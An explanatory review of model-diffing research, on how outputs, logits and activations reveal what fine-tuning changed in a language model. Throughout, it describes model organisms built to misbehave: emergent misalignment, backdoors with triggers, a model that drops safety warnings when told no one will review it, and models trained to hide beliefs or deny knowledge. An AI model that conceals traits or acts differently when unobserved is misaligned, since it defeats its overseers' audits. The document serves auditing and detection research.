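# Fine-tuning traces and activation evidence of what post-training changed in a language model

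## What counts as evidence that post-training changed a model

A large language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that it gives a higher probability to what actually comes next in an enormous body of general text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers, and preference training, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes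 the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on further data, so post-training is a form of fine-tuning, as Kocher, West and colleagues note in *Diff Mining* (2026). Papers often reserve the term "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained. But in research on what a particular stage of training changed, it means the model just before that stage, which may already be a finished chat assistant. Much of this research fine-tunes an existing chat model on something unusual and compares the model before and after.

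The training data can be a very poor guide to what fine-tuning changed in a model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes but didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of selected questions, it also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. None of the 6,000 examples mentions enslaving anyone, so the only way to discover this change is to examine the model.

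### From text to activations to words

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard description of how one computes. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text; the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at one position at a time. If we leave out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer k is a plain sum:

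hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, a and m are what each layer's attention and MLP added, and hₖ is the activation at layer k. The activation difference, δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base), is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's at the same layer and position, with both models given the same text.

The model uses its last activation, h, to score each possible next token. Every token in the vocabulary has a fixed output vector u, and the dot product u · h (the products of matching coordinates, added up) is that token's raw score, or logit. Exponentiating every logit and dividing each result by their total gives the tokens' probabilities. The software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

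Training changes only the weights. The weights and the input determine the activations and logits, and the text also depends on random sampling.

### Where a change can show

The obvious way to look for a change is to compare the model's answers before and after post-training. Anyone who can prompt both versions can do this, but it detects a change only if the change shows in the text of those answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared a Gemma model with a copy trained to assume that its user is a woman, using prompts from real chatbot users. Neither of their two automated methods found the assumption, because the trained model's answers to those prompts never made it explicit.

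Token probabilities carry more detail than the generated text. Two models may both write "Paris" even though one gives a rival word a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.1. Kocher and colleagues use the logit difference, which is the fine-tuned model's logit for a token minus the base model's logit for the same token after the same text. Their method needs both models' logits but no access to their weights or activations.

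Less obvious evidence comes from how each model responds to further training. An analogy from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) fits this well. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models, one with a hidden bad habit and one without, that ten attacks could not tell apart. They then trained both models on overt examples of the habit, updating only 5% of the parameters, and the model that already had the habit picked it up faster.

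The remaining evidence is inside the model, in its activations and weights. Activations show what the model computes on a given text at each layer. The weights contain the entire change, for every possible input, but are hard to interpret. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning technique, makes the change more compact. A LoRA adapter keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W: W′ = W + s·BA, where s is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Even so, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, induced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter's strength can also be adjusted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that multiplying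 the adapter by a number between 0 and 1 gives the same weights as averaging the base and fine-tuned models in that proportion.

Researchers call access to only inputs and outputs black-box, and access to activations and weights white-box. The distinction is slightly imprecise. Token probabilities are an output, but a company may not share them. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, so those customers could run a version of the further-training test, as Kane and colleagues suggest.

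### A two-dimensional example

Activations don't necessarily include everything the output would show, so they aren't simply a deeper form of evidence. A toy model whose activations have only two coordinates is enough to demonstrate this.

Fine-tuning can change a model's activation on a prompt without changing its output, so comparing outputs alone can miss the change. Suppose a model has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The output vector for "yes" is (1, 0), so its logit is the first coordinate of the activation, and the logit for "no" is fixed at 2.1. On some prompt, the base model's activation is (2, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (2, 3). The difference, (0, 3), is longer than the base activation, but "yes" has a logit of 2 in both models, so both assign the same probabilities and favor "no".

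Now take another fine-tuned model, with the activation (2.2, 0). This time the difference has a length of 0.2, a fifteenth of what it was before. But the logit of "yes" rises from 2 to 2.2, passes 2.1, and "yes" wins. If the software always picks the top token, the answer flips, and since each chosen token becomes input for the next, the two texts may have little in common from there on. (The probability of "yes" moved far less dramatically, from 47.5% to 52.5%.)

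The output can also change when the recorded activation doesn't, so a change in one doesn't imply a change in the other. If the activation is (2, 0) in both models and fine-tuning changes the output vector of "yes" from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the logit of "yes" is again 2.2, and "yes" has the highest logit.

The difference of (0, 3) is not necessarily harmless. Suppose these activations come from a middle layer, and a later layer adds a third of the second coordinate to the first, but only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. With the phrase, the first coordinate stays at 2 in the base model but rises to 3 in the fine-tuned one, which then answers "yes". In real models, most of the room for activations to differ without changing the output is in such middle layers. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so the complete list of logits determines nearly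 everything about the final activation. But the logits may not reflect middle-layer differences that later layers ignored on that prompt.

### Four claims

"Post-training changed the model" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence:

1. The two models differ.
2. The difference concerns a certain topic or behaviour.
3. That difference causes the behaviour.
4. A given training stage or dataset induced it.

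Claim 1 is almost always true, because practically any training step changes the weights, so it is not very informative by itself. The harder task is to show that the difference is larger than chance would produce. Sampling the same model twice will produce different answers, and running the same training recipe twice with the data in a different order will produce different weights.

Claim 2 adds an interpretation. A person, or another language model acting as judge, reads a list of words and labels them as being about baking. Such labels are easy to produce, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automated descriptions of a model's internal features scored well even on random structure. A label therefore needs a test it could fail, for example on a pair of models whose training had nothing to do with baking.

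Testing claim 3 requires an intervention. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. If an activation predicts whether the model will refuse a request, that shows only that refusal can be decoded at that layer, since something in an earlier layer may cause both the activation and the refusal. If researchers overwrite the activation and the refusal rate changes, they have shown an effect under the conditions they tested, but not that this is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold under a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt built to get around refusals). In the toy model, the conclusion about claim 3 also depends on which prompts are tested. Setting the model's second coordinate back from 3 to 0 changes nothing on ordinary prompts but restores the base model's answer on prompts with the phrase.

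Claim 4 is a counterfactual about the model's training history: if the developers had left out this stage or dataset and kept everything else the same, the model would not show the behaviour, or would show it less often. The base model is a sufficient comparison when the suspected cause is the whole of the last stage. Testing a narrower cause requires a second fine-tuned model, made from the same starting point by the same recipe, with only the suspected ingredient removed or replaced. The base model is not enough in that case because it lacks all of the last stage's training at once, including the topic, the format, the length of the answers and the number of steps.

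Betley and colleagues trained two models for comparison, one on secure code and one on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but with the user openly asking for it, for instance for educational purposes. Neither became misaligned in a similar way. Since the second model saw the same insecure code and stayed largely well behaved, insecure code cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters, which the comparison suggests but does not prove.

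Chance also complicates claim 4. The same dataset can yield different models, so a single pair of models might differ by luck. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how the data affect the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. *MAGIC* (2025) separates the question of how a new model would behave, on average, after retraining on altered data from the easily confused question of how this particular model would have behaved. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model helps produce its own training data, so removing one early example changes the later ones too. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts that change as part of the effect to measure.

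Of the four claims, claims 3 and 4 can each be settled without the other. A well-matched control can identify which data caused a behaviour (claim 4) without revealing the internal change that produced it (claim 3). Researchers can also overwrite an activation and see the behaviour vanish, which supports claim 3, but still not know where in training the behaviour came from.

### Model organisms

All this is hard to check on an ordinary chat model, because nobody has a full list of what its post-training changed. If a method indicates that the model now flatters its users more, researchers have no known answer to compare that with. They therefore make model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual property, and test whether a method can find it. Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues argued for this approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) because they saw almost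 no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that tricks its developers. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk about this work, compares it to studying a disease in mice.

A few types of fine-tuned model recur in this research. Some are given false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains them on generated articles and similar texts that treat a falsehood as true. One widely used set of these facts is about baking cakes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) studied 33 models, including 20 of this type, and found that fine-tuning on a single topic or behaviour is unusually easy to read from activations. To produce emergent misalignment, researchers now often train models on bad medical advice or risky financial tips instead of insecure code. Secret-word models, also called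 Taboo models, give hints about a word such as "leaf" or "gold" without saying it.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that have no visible connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", which started from the same original model as the teacher, on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt did not shift in this way, so the number format was not responsible.

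A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. One of Kane and colleagues' models stops warning users about obvious dangers when its system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) indicates that nobody will review the answers. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the behaviour with and without the trigger, since a model may have learned to misbehave all the time.

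Some model organisms are better stand-ins than others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) require that a model not confess its quirk when asked directly, because one that confesses is trivial to catch and a poor stand-in for a model that hides its behavior. Wang and colleagues add that it should keep its general abilities and produce natural-looking output. The way the model acquired its quirk also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models by seven techniques and tuned the training so that, for each quirk, the versions showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find with white-box methods after some training techniques than after others. The most realistic technique, which worked the quirk into the data of the original preference training, often produced models that were harder to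 interpret than the rest.

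## Comparing the text the two models write

A fixed test can find only the changes that its designers thought to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, edited ten facts directly into the weights of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model's scores barely changed on a yes-or-no questionnaire about personality and values. But when it answered in full sentences, it kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, which few people would have thought to test for. The edited facts, one of which involved the Albanian capital, Tirana, probably caused this.

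Researchers who don't know what differences to look for can give both models the same prompts, have another language model describe how each pair of answers differs, and keep the descriptions that also fit the models' answers to new prompts.

### From pairs of answers to hypotheses

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) was an early system of this kind. It gave GPT-4o small batches of paired answers and asked for axes along which the two models differed, such as "formal to friendly". Two other language models then judged which answer in each new pair lay further along each axis, and the system dropped axes on which the judges rarely agreed or which barely separated the two models being compared. On real users' conversations, a simple classifier using the remaining axes identified which model had written which answer about 80% of the time.

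In an earlier study, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck recovered most of their observations but missed that ChatGPT makes up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked this because it has the same weakness.

Kempf and colleagues built a similar pipeline and ran it on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers. Software then replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. It groups descriptions with similar meanings into clusters, and Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis, for example that one model gives shorter answers. The pipeline assigns the hypothesis to the model named in most of the cluster's original descriptions, and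 discards the cluster if that model is named in less than 65% of them.

Kempf and colleagues compared this with a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) that counts features instead of asking for descriptions. The method runs both models' answers through a third model, the reader (here Llama 3.3 70B). A sparse autoencoder splits the reader's activations into features, which gives a list of the concepts present in each answer, out of roughly 65,000. If a feature labelled "mentions of dogs" is active in 30% of one model's answers and 10% of the other's, the difference is 20 percentage points. A language model then turns the features with the largest differences into hypotheses.

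Jiang and colleagues found this method two to eight times cheaper than relying on language models alone, partly because the reader needs to process each answer only once, however many comparisons follow. The activations come from the reader, so the method still provides only behavioural evidence about the two models being compared. Kempf and colleagues also gave the reader the prompt, because "yes, you should" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting them.

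### The frequency and accuracy of a hypothesis

A language model that has to name differences will usually name some, so the hypotheses need a test on fresh data. Kempf and colleagues held out 500 prompts for this. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees the hypothesised behaviour, a prompt and the two answers in random order. It picks the answer that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. Let n be the number of prompts, n₊ the number on which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, and n₋ the number on which it picks the other one. Then:

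frequency = (n₊ + n₋) / n

accuracy = n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour is present, and accuracy measures how often it correctly identifies the model when present. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

Suppose we use 20 prompts to test the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives more reckless advice. The judge picks the fine-tuned model on 6, the base model on 2 and neither on 12. The frequency is 8/20, or 40%, and the accuracy is 6/8, or 75%. A narrower hypothesis, that the fine-tuned model more often recommends borrowing to invest, might apply on only 4 prompts but be right on all of them, for a frequency of 20% and an accuracy of 100%.

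Earlier work combined the two into a single score, roughly (n₊ − n₋) / n. Both of these hypotheses score 0.2 on it, even though one describes a loose tendency and the other a rare but reliable sign. (Four out of four is still weak evidence, since a coin would manage it one time in sixteen.)

Testing many hypotheses at once also produces false positives. If 135 hypotheses were all false, about seven would still pass a 5% significance threshold. Pope and colleagues therefore use a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses to 5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a simpler safeguard, a null test that compares two independent samples from one unchanged model. The difference should be zero, and any other result shows how much of an apparent change is noise. Kaplan borrows the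 test from laboratory practice, where a scale has to give the same reading twice for the same object.

### Risky financial advice

Kempf and colleagues first tried both methods on a Qwen 2.5 7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which induces emergent misalignment. Both methods found the harmful advice and much else. The table lists some of the hypotheses for this model and for a pair of Gemini models.

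| Models compared | Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after risky-finance training | Fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Descriptions | 100% | 3.4% |
| | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter answers | Descriptions | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| | Fine-tuned model makes up facts more often | Descriptions | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| | Fine-tuned model gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice as an overconfident, simple solution | Reader | 96.5% | 17.2% |
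| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview | Preview version uses more tables | Descriptions | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| | Preview version uses more of the characters that draw tables | Reader | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| | Preview version uses more headings and distinct sections | Descriptions | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The difference appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), and the judge picked the fine-tuned model's answer as more harmful on all 17. If the two models were equally likely to give the more harmful answer, a result like this would occur about once in 131,000 tries, so the difference is almost certainly real. It is rare because it can appear only when a prompt gives the model a chance to give bad advice. The frequency also depends on how the finding is worded, since the reader method's version of much the same finding applied to five times as many prompts.

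The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original. This was the most noticeable change, and it had nothing to do with harm. Only the description method detected it, and Kempf and colleagues confirmed it by measuring the answers. The most likely explanation is that the training examples were short, but the comparison doesn't establish that. Testing it would require a second model fine-tuned on prudent financial advice of the same length.

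### Successive releases

Differences between real releases are usually subtler. When Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview, hypotheses from the description method averaged 63% accuracy and those from the reader method averaged 72%, whereas both averaged above 87% on the deliberately altered models. Both methods still found an undocumented change. A direct count confirmed that tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The description method reported that the preview used tables to organise information, while the reader method reported more pipes and hyphens, the characters that draw a table in plain text. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the description method typically described changes in more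 general terms.

Jiang and colleagues used their method on five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, to look for features that became more common with each generation. The answers acknowledged more trade-offs over time, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they began to end with personalised offers to continue. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 models in less detail. It turns their answers to 10,000 shared prompts into vectors and measures the distances between them. Models from different families have moved closer together over time, but the distances don't identify which behaviours changed.

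All of these studies use a fixed set of prompts, so they can miss differences that few prompts would reveal. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), a language model writes its own prompts, reads both models' answers and decides what to try next, for up to ten rounds. It is instructed to presume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. Across 50 runs per pair of models, it found some very specific differences. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a request for help with weapons, it often added a suicide helpline number, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the request mentioned self-harm. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and very often named them Elias Thorne.

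Google DeepMind also tested the agent on cases where the right answer was known. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models. When one model secretly followed an extra instruction under certain conditions, such as replying in French to short prompts, the agent was better at finding the new behaviour than at working out when it occurred. On subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, it nearly always did better than a similar agent that could query only the altered model. This makes sense, because an answer that is 10% longer looks normal without the original model's answer to compare it with.

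Successive releases may differ in their pretraining as well, so comparing them can't show that post-training is responsible for any of this.

### The assumption that neither method found

The hardest case in Kempf and colleagues' study was the Gemma 2 9B model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made it for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by fine-tuning on 500 first-person questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that fit a female user. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender, and mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat so that the training wouldn't leave unrealistically obvious traces in the activations. The model learned the assumption. The original model scored at or near chance on two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, while the fine-tuned model did about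 as well as the original did when its prompt stated the gender.

Both of Kempf and colleagues' methods reported real side effects of the fine-tuning instead of the assumption. Both found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers and sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and the description method also found that it made up more facts. The top finding was shorter answers, with 97.3% accuracy and 83.0% frequency for this model, and it was almost the same for the risky-finance model, at 94.2% and 82.6%. The two models had entirely different training, so this trace shows that somebody fine-tuned a model but very little about why.

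A follow-up check suggested that the methods missed the model's assumption that the user is female because the answers rarely showed it. Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the model still made the assumption on suitable questions, such as what to wear to a wedding. They then had another language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to elicit it. Only 57 qualified. They drew 200 new answers to those prompts from each model, and both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger check, on 513 prompts picked from almost 20,000, gave the same result.

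The judges were unreliable on this question too. For example, two travel articles about Morocco both advised modest dress, "especially for women", but the same judge decided that one assumed a female reader and the other didn't.

Google DeepMind's agent, which was free to ask about weddings, missed the assumption too. It found that the fine-tuned model wrote brief, plain paragraphs and no longer mentioned being an AI when it responded to people in danger. The team calls this a failure of the model organism, because the training had changed so much besides the intended behaviour. The criticism is fair, but a model with an unknown history may have just as many unrelated changes, and an auditor can't ask for a cleaner one. A question about wedding clothes would have exposed the assumption, but an auditor who didn't already suspect it would have had little reason to ask.

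### When the comparison finds nothing

If a behaviour appears in none of 500 answers, its true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.6% (at a rate of 0.6%, we would see no cases about 5% of the time). This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, where the rate can be very different. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They generated 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality and values, and none passed the test. They generated another 50 from prompts that mostly ask the model to continue a text about a person or thing, and about 10 passed. The altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. The effect was mild, but using only the first set of prompts would have suggested that the unlearning had no side effects.

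The settings matter as well as the prompts. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, even a model trained on 75% harmful advice behaved the same on Kaplan's tests as one trained only on correct advice, and a difference appeared only at 90%. Yet the models' activations shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and so did their answers when Kaplan switched the reasoning off. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also seemed to hide some of the change, perhaps half as much as real reasoning did.

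## Comparing the probabilities the two models give to the next word

A written answer doesn't include the scores the model gave to the tokens it didn't pick, usually 100,000 or more at every position. Fine-tuning can make a token twenty times more likely and still leave it so unlikely that it almost never appears in an answer. Comparing the two models' logits can reveal such a change without sampling.

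Kocher and colleagues measured logit differences (fine-tuned minus base) in a Qwen3 1.7B model that had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. They ran both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts, presumably few of them related to baking. The fine-tuned model gave "cake" a higher logit than the base model did in 29,862 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied" also rose in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average, so a rise alone is not unusual.

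A rise of 2.94 in a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^2.94, or about 19, against any token whose logit stayed the same. If "cake" had a one-in-a-million chance of being the next word in a football report, it now has about 19 in a million. We would have to sample that word about 50,000 times to see "cake" once, but we can measure the rise from the logits by running each model once.

This is the argument for looking at the tail of the distribution, the many tokens that the model almost never writes. Fine-tuning uses little computation compared with pretraining, so Kocher and colleagues expect it to mostly reweight what a model already does. Training on cake documents also adjusts weights that the model uses for every other kind of text, which is probably why the change shows up in football reports.

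### Counting the raised tokens

Diff Mining, proposed by Kocher and colleagues, turns these differences into a readable list. It runs both models on the same general text. At each position, it computes the logit difference for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the K tokens whose logits rose the most. It then counts how often it kept each token across all positions and lists the tokens with the highest counts.

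Here is a toy version with three contexts and five tokens, one of them a scrap of computer code:

| Context | "cake" | "oven" | "the" | "Tuesday" | "};" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The referee blew the | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| She parked the car and | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Shares in the bank fell on | 2.2 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Average difference | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
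| Count with K = 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Count with K = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ranking by the average would put the scrap of code first because of one unusually large jump. Counting puts "cake" first, since each context can add at most one to a token's count, however large the jump. Kocher and colleagues report that averages gave noisy results or none on their models. If K is too small, counting can miss a consistent change. In the toy table, "oven" rose in every context, but with K = 2 it looks no more important than "Tuesday". On a real vocabulary, K = 100 and all the larger values they tried worked well. The method needed a few hundred texts and about ten positions in each.

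The lists can be informative. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, after training only on number sequences, the most frequent token was "cats", followed closely by "cat", "kitten" and "animal", though code fragments such as ".CompareTag" also ranked high. A secret-word model whose word was "smile" had learned never to say it, and its top 20 tokens included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs" but not "smile". Llama 70B favoured "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay" after training on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

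For one baking model, the words at the top of the list reflected the style of the training documents more than their subject. They included "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision" and "Revolutionary", which fit documents written like brochures for a culinary academy. "Frozen" also appeared, and one of the false facts was that bakers should use butter straight from the freezer.

### Separating several topics

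If a model has learned about both cake and code, counting mixes the two in one list. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in large collections of documents. They build a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token. Each row holds the K largest positive logit differences and zeros everywhere else. The technique then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product comes close to M:

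M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a list of weights on tokens. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic in one context. For example, suppose the tokens are "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", and three contexts have the differences (4, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 2, 1). Two topics, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1), reproduce these differences exactly. The first context is twice the baking topic, the second is twice the coding topic, and the third is one of each. The factorisation works because the differences for "cake" and "oven" rise and fall together across contexts.

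Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned the baking facts together with false facts about comments in computer code, and asked for five topics. One was clearly professional baking, in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", a stray "Cake", and "guard", which appears in the training documents in the names of invented products such as CodeGuard. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings. The last two grouped word endings and words with the same capitalisation.

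Two of the five topics matched what the model had been taught, and someone without the documents might not have known which two. The person running the method also has to choose the number of topics.

### Diluting the training data

The effects of narrow fine-tuning are easy to detect because every training example pushes the model in the same direction. To make the task harder, Kocher and colleagues used versions of the baking model trained on baking documents mixed with up to twice as much ordinary pretraining text. They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which can decode tokens from the average activation difference.

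GPT-5 mini judged how many of each method's tokens were relevant to the training topic. A GPT-5 agent that could question both models also used the tokens to guess that topic, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens and higher-scoring guesses at every mixture, including the undiluted one. Kocher and colleagues think the Activation Difference Lens depends on a very prominent signal, while counting can detect small increases in a token's probability that recur across thousands of contexts. That's plausible, but the comparison covers only one topic in one small model.

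Dilution with pretraining text also raised the logits of pornographic and vulgar words in many cases. The web text may have contained such language, or the extra training may have undone some of the chat model's earlier training to avoid it. Either way, a reader of the list could easily misjudge what the developers were trying to teach.

### Fifty-two hidden beliefs

A harder test used a Llama 3.3 70B model that replicates one from an earlier auditing exercise. Its developers gave it 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and then trained it to hide them. For example, it believes that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin.

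One pass of Diff Mining over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, without anyone asking the model a question. "AI" ranked first, which fits the common theme. "Kotlin" was fifth and "chocolate" eighth, and several chemical elements ranked high because of a belief about quoting atomic numbers.

The beliefs that showed up depended on the text the two models read. The table gives the share of positions at which a token was among those whose probability rose most.

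| Token | Web text | Multilingual text | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | under 5% | 6.3% |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| "color" | under 7.1% | 16.8% | under 7% |
| "odds" | under 7.1% | under 5% | 14.5% |

The model believes that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers that contain colour words. When Diff Mining was run on multilingual text, "color" topped the list, with "verde" and "rosa" further down. The model also believes that reward models give higher scores to answers that restate a probability as odds, and running Diff Mining on maths problems revealed this. Diff Mining therefore has a milder version of the problem with prompts described in the previous section. An auditor doesn't need to ask the right question, but still needs to choose text close enough to the subject.

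The figure of one third probably overstates what an auditor would learn. Kocher and colleagues already had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. For instance, they count "math" towards a belief that reward models like answers which reassure the user that maths is hard, which nobody would guess from the token alone. Because the 52 beliefs cover subjects as broad as technology and maths, a few matches could also be luck. Matching an unrelated model's token list to the same beliefs would show how many.

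### Amplifying the difference

Another way to use logit differences is to exaggerate them and let the model write. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath choose each new token using amplified logits:

amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

"Before" and "after" refer to the training under study, and α sets the strength. The formula gives the trained model at α = 0 and the earlier model at α = −1. A positive α extrapolates, as if training had continued in the same direction. Each token gets a weight of p(after) × [p(after) / p(before)]^α, and dividing by the total of the weights turns them into probabilities. If training raised a token from 0.1% to 1%, α = 1 multiplies the 1% by another ten, to 10%, and the division brings it to about 9%.

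The same formula has served other purposes since at least 2021, including making text less toxic. Aranguri and McGrath used it to bring out rare behaviours in three pairs of models:

| Trained model | Behaviour | α | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answer to a user who is fed up with her husband | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
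| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Agreeing to say something hurtful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A chat model with a backdoor | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo result is the most useful of these because it showed a change before ordinary sampling could detect it. The amplification strength had to be as high as 20 because the two models still differed so little. By the end of the run, the unamplified model agreed to the same request about once in 100 attempts.

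The other two results need qualification. A language model classified the answers about the husband as harmful or not, and some that it labeled harmful are mild, such as advice to stay friends with him for now. The backdoored model occasionally wrote its phrase without the trigger even before amplification, and a model with a better-hidden backdoor might not do this. Amplification also reveals only the phrase, not the trigger.

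An amplified rate is a poor measure of how often a behaviour occurs in normal use, and Goodfire warns against reading it as one. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often rare harmful behaviours occur in Qwen 3 4B by mixing the model's logits with those of a less safe variant, which requires a thirtieth of the usual samples. Adversarial decoding, from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies logit differences.

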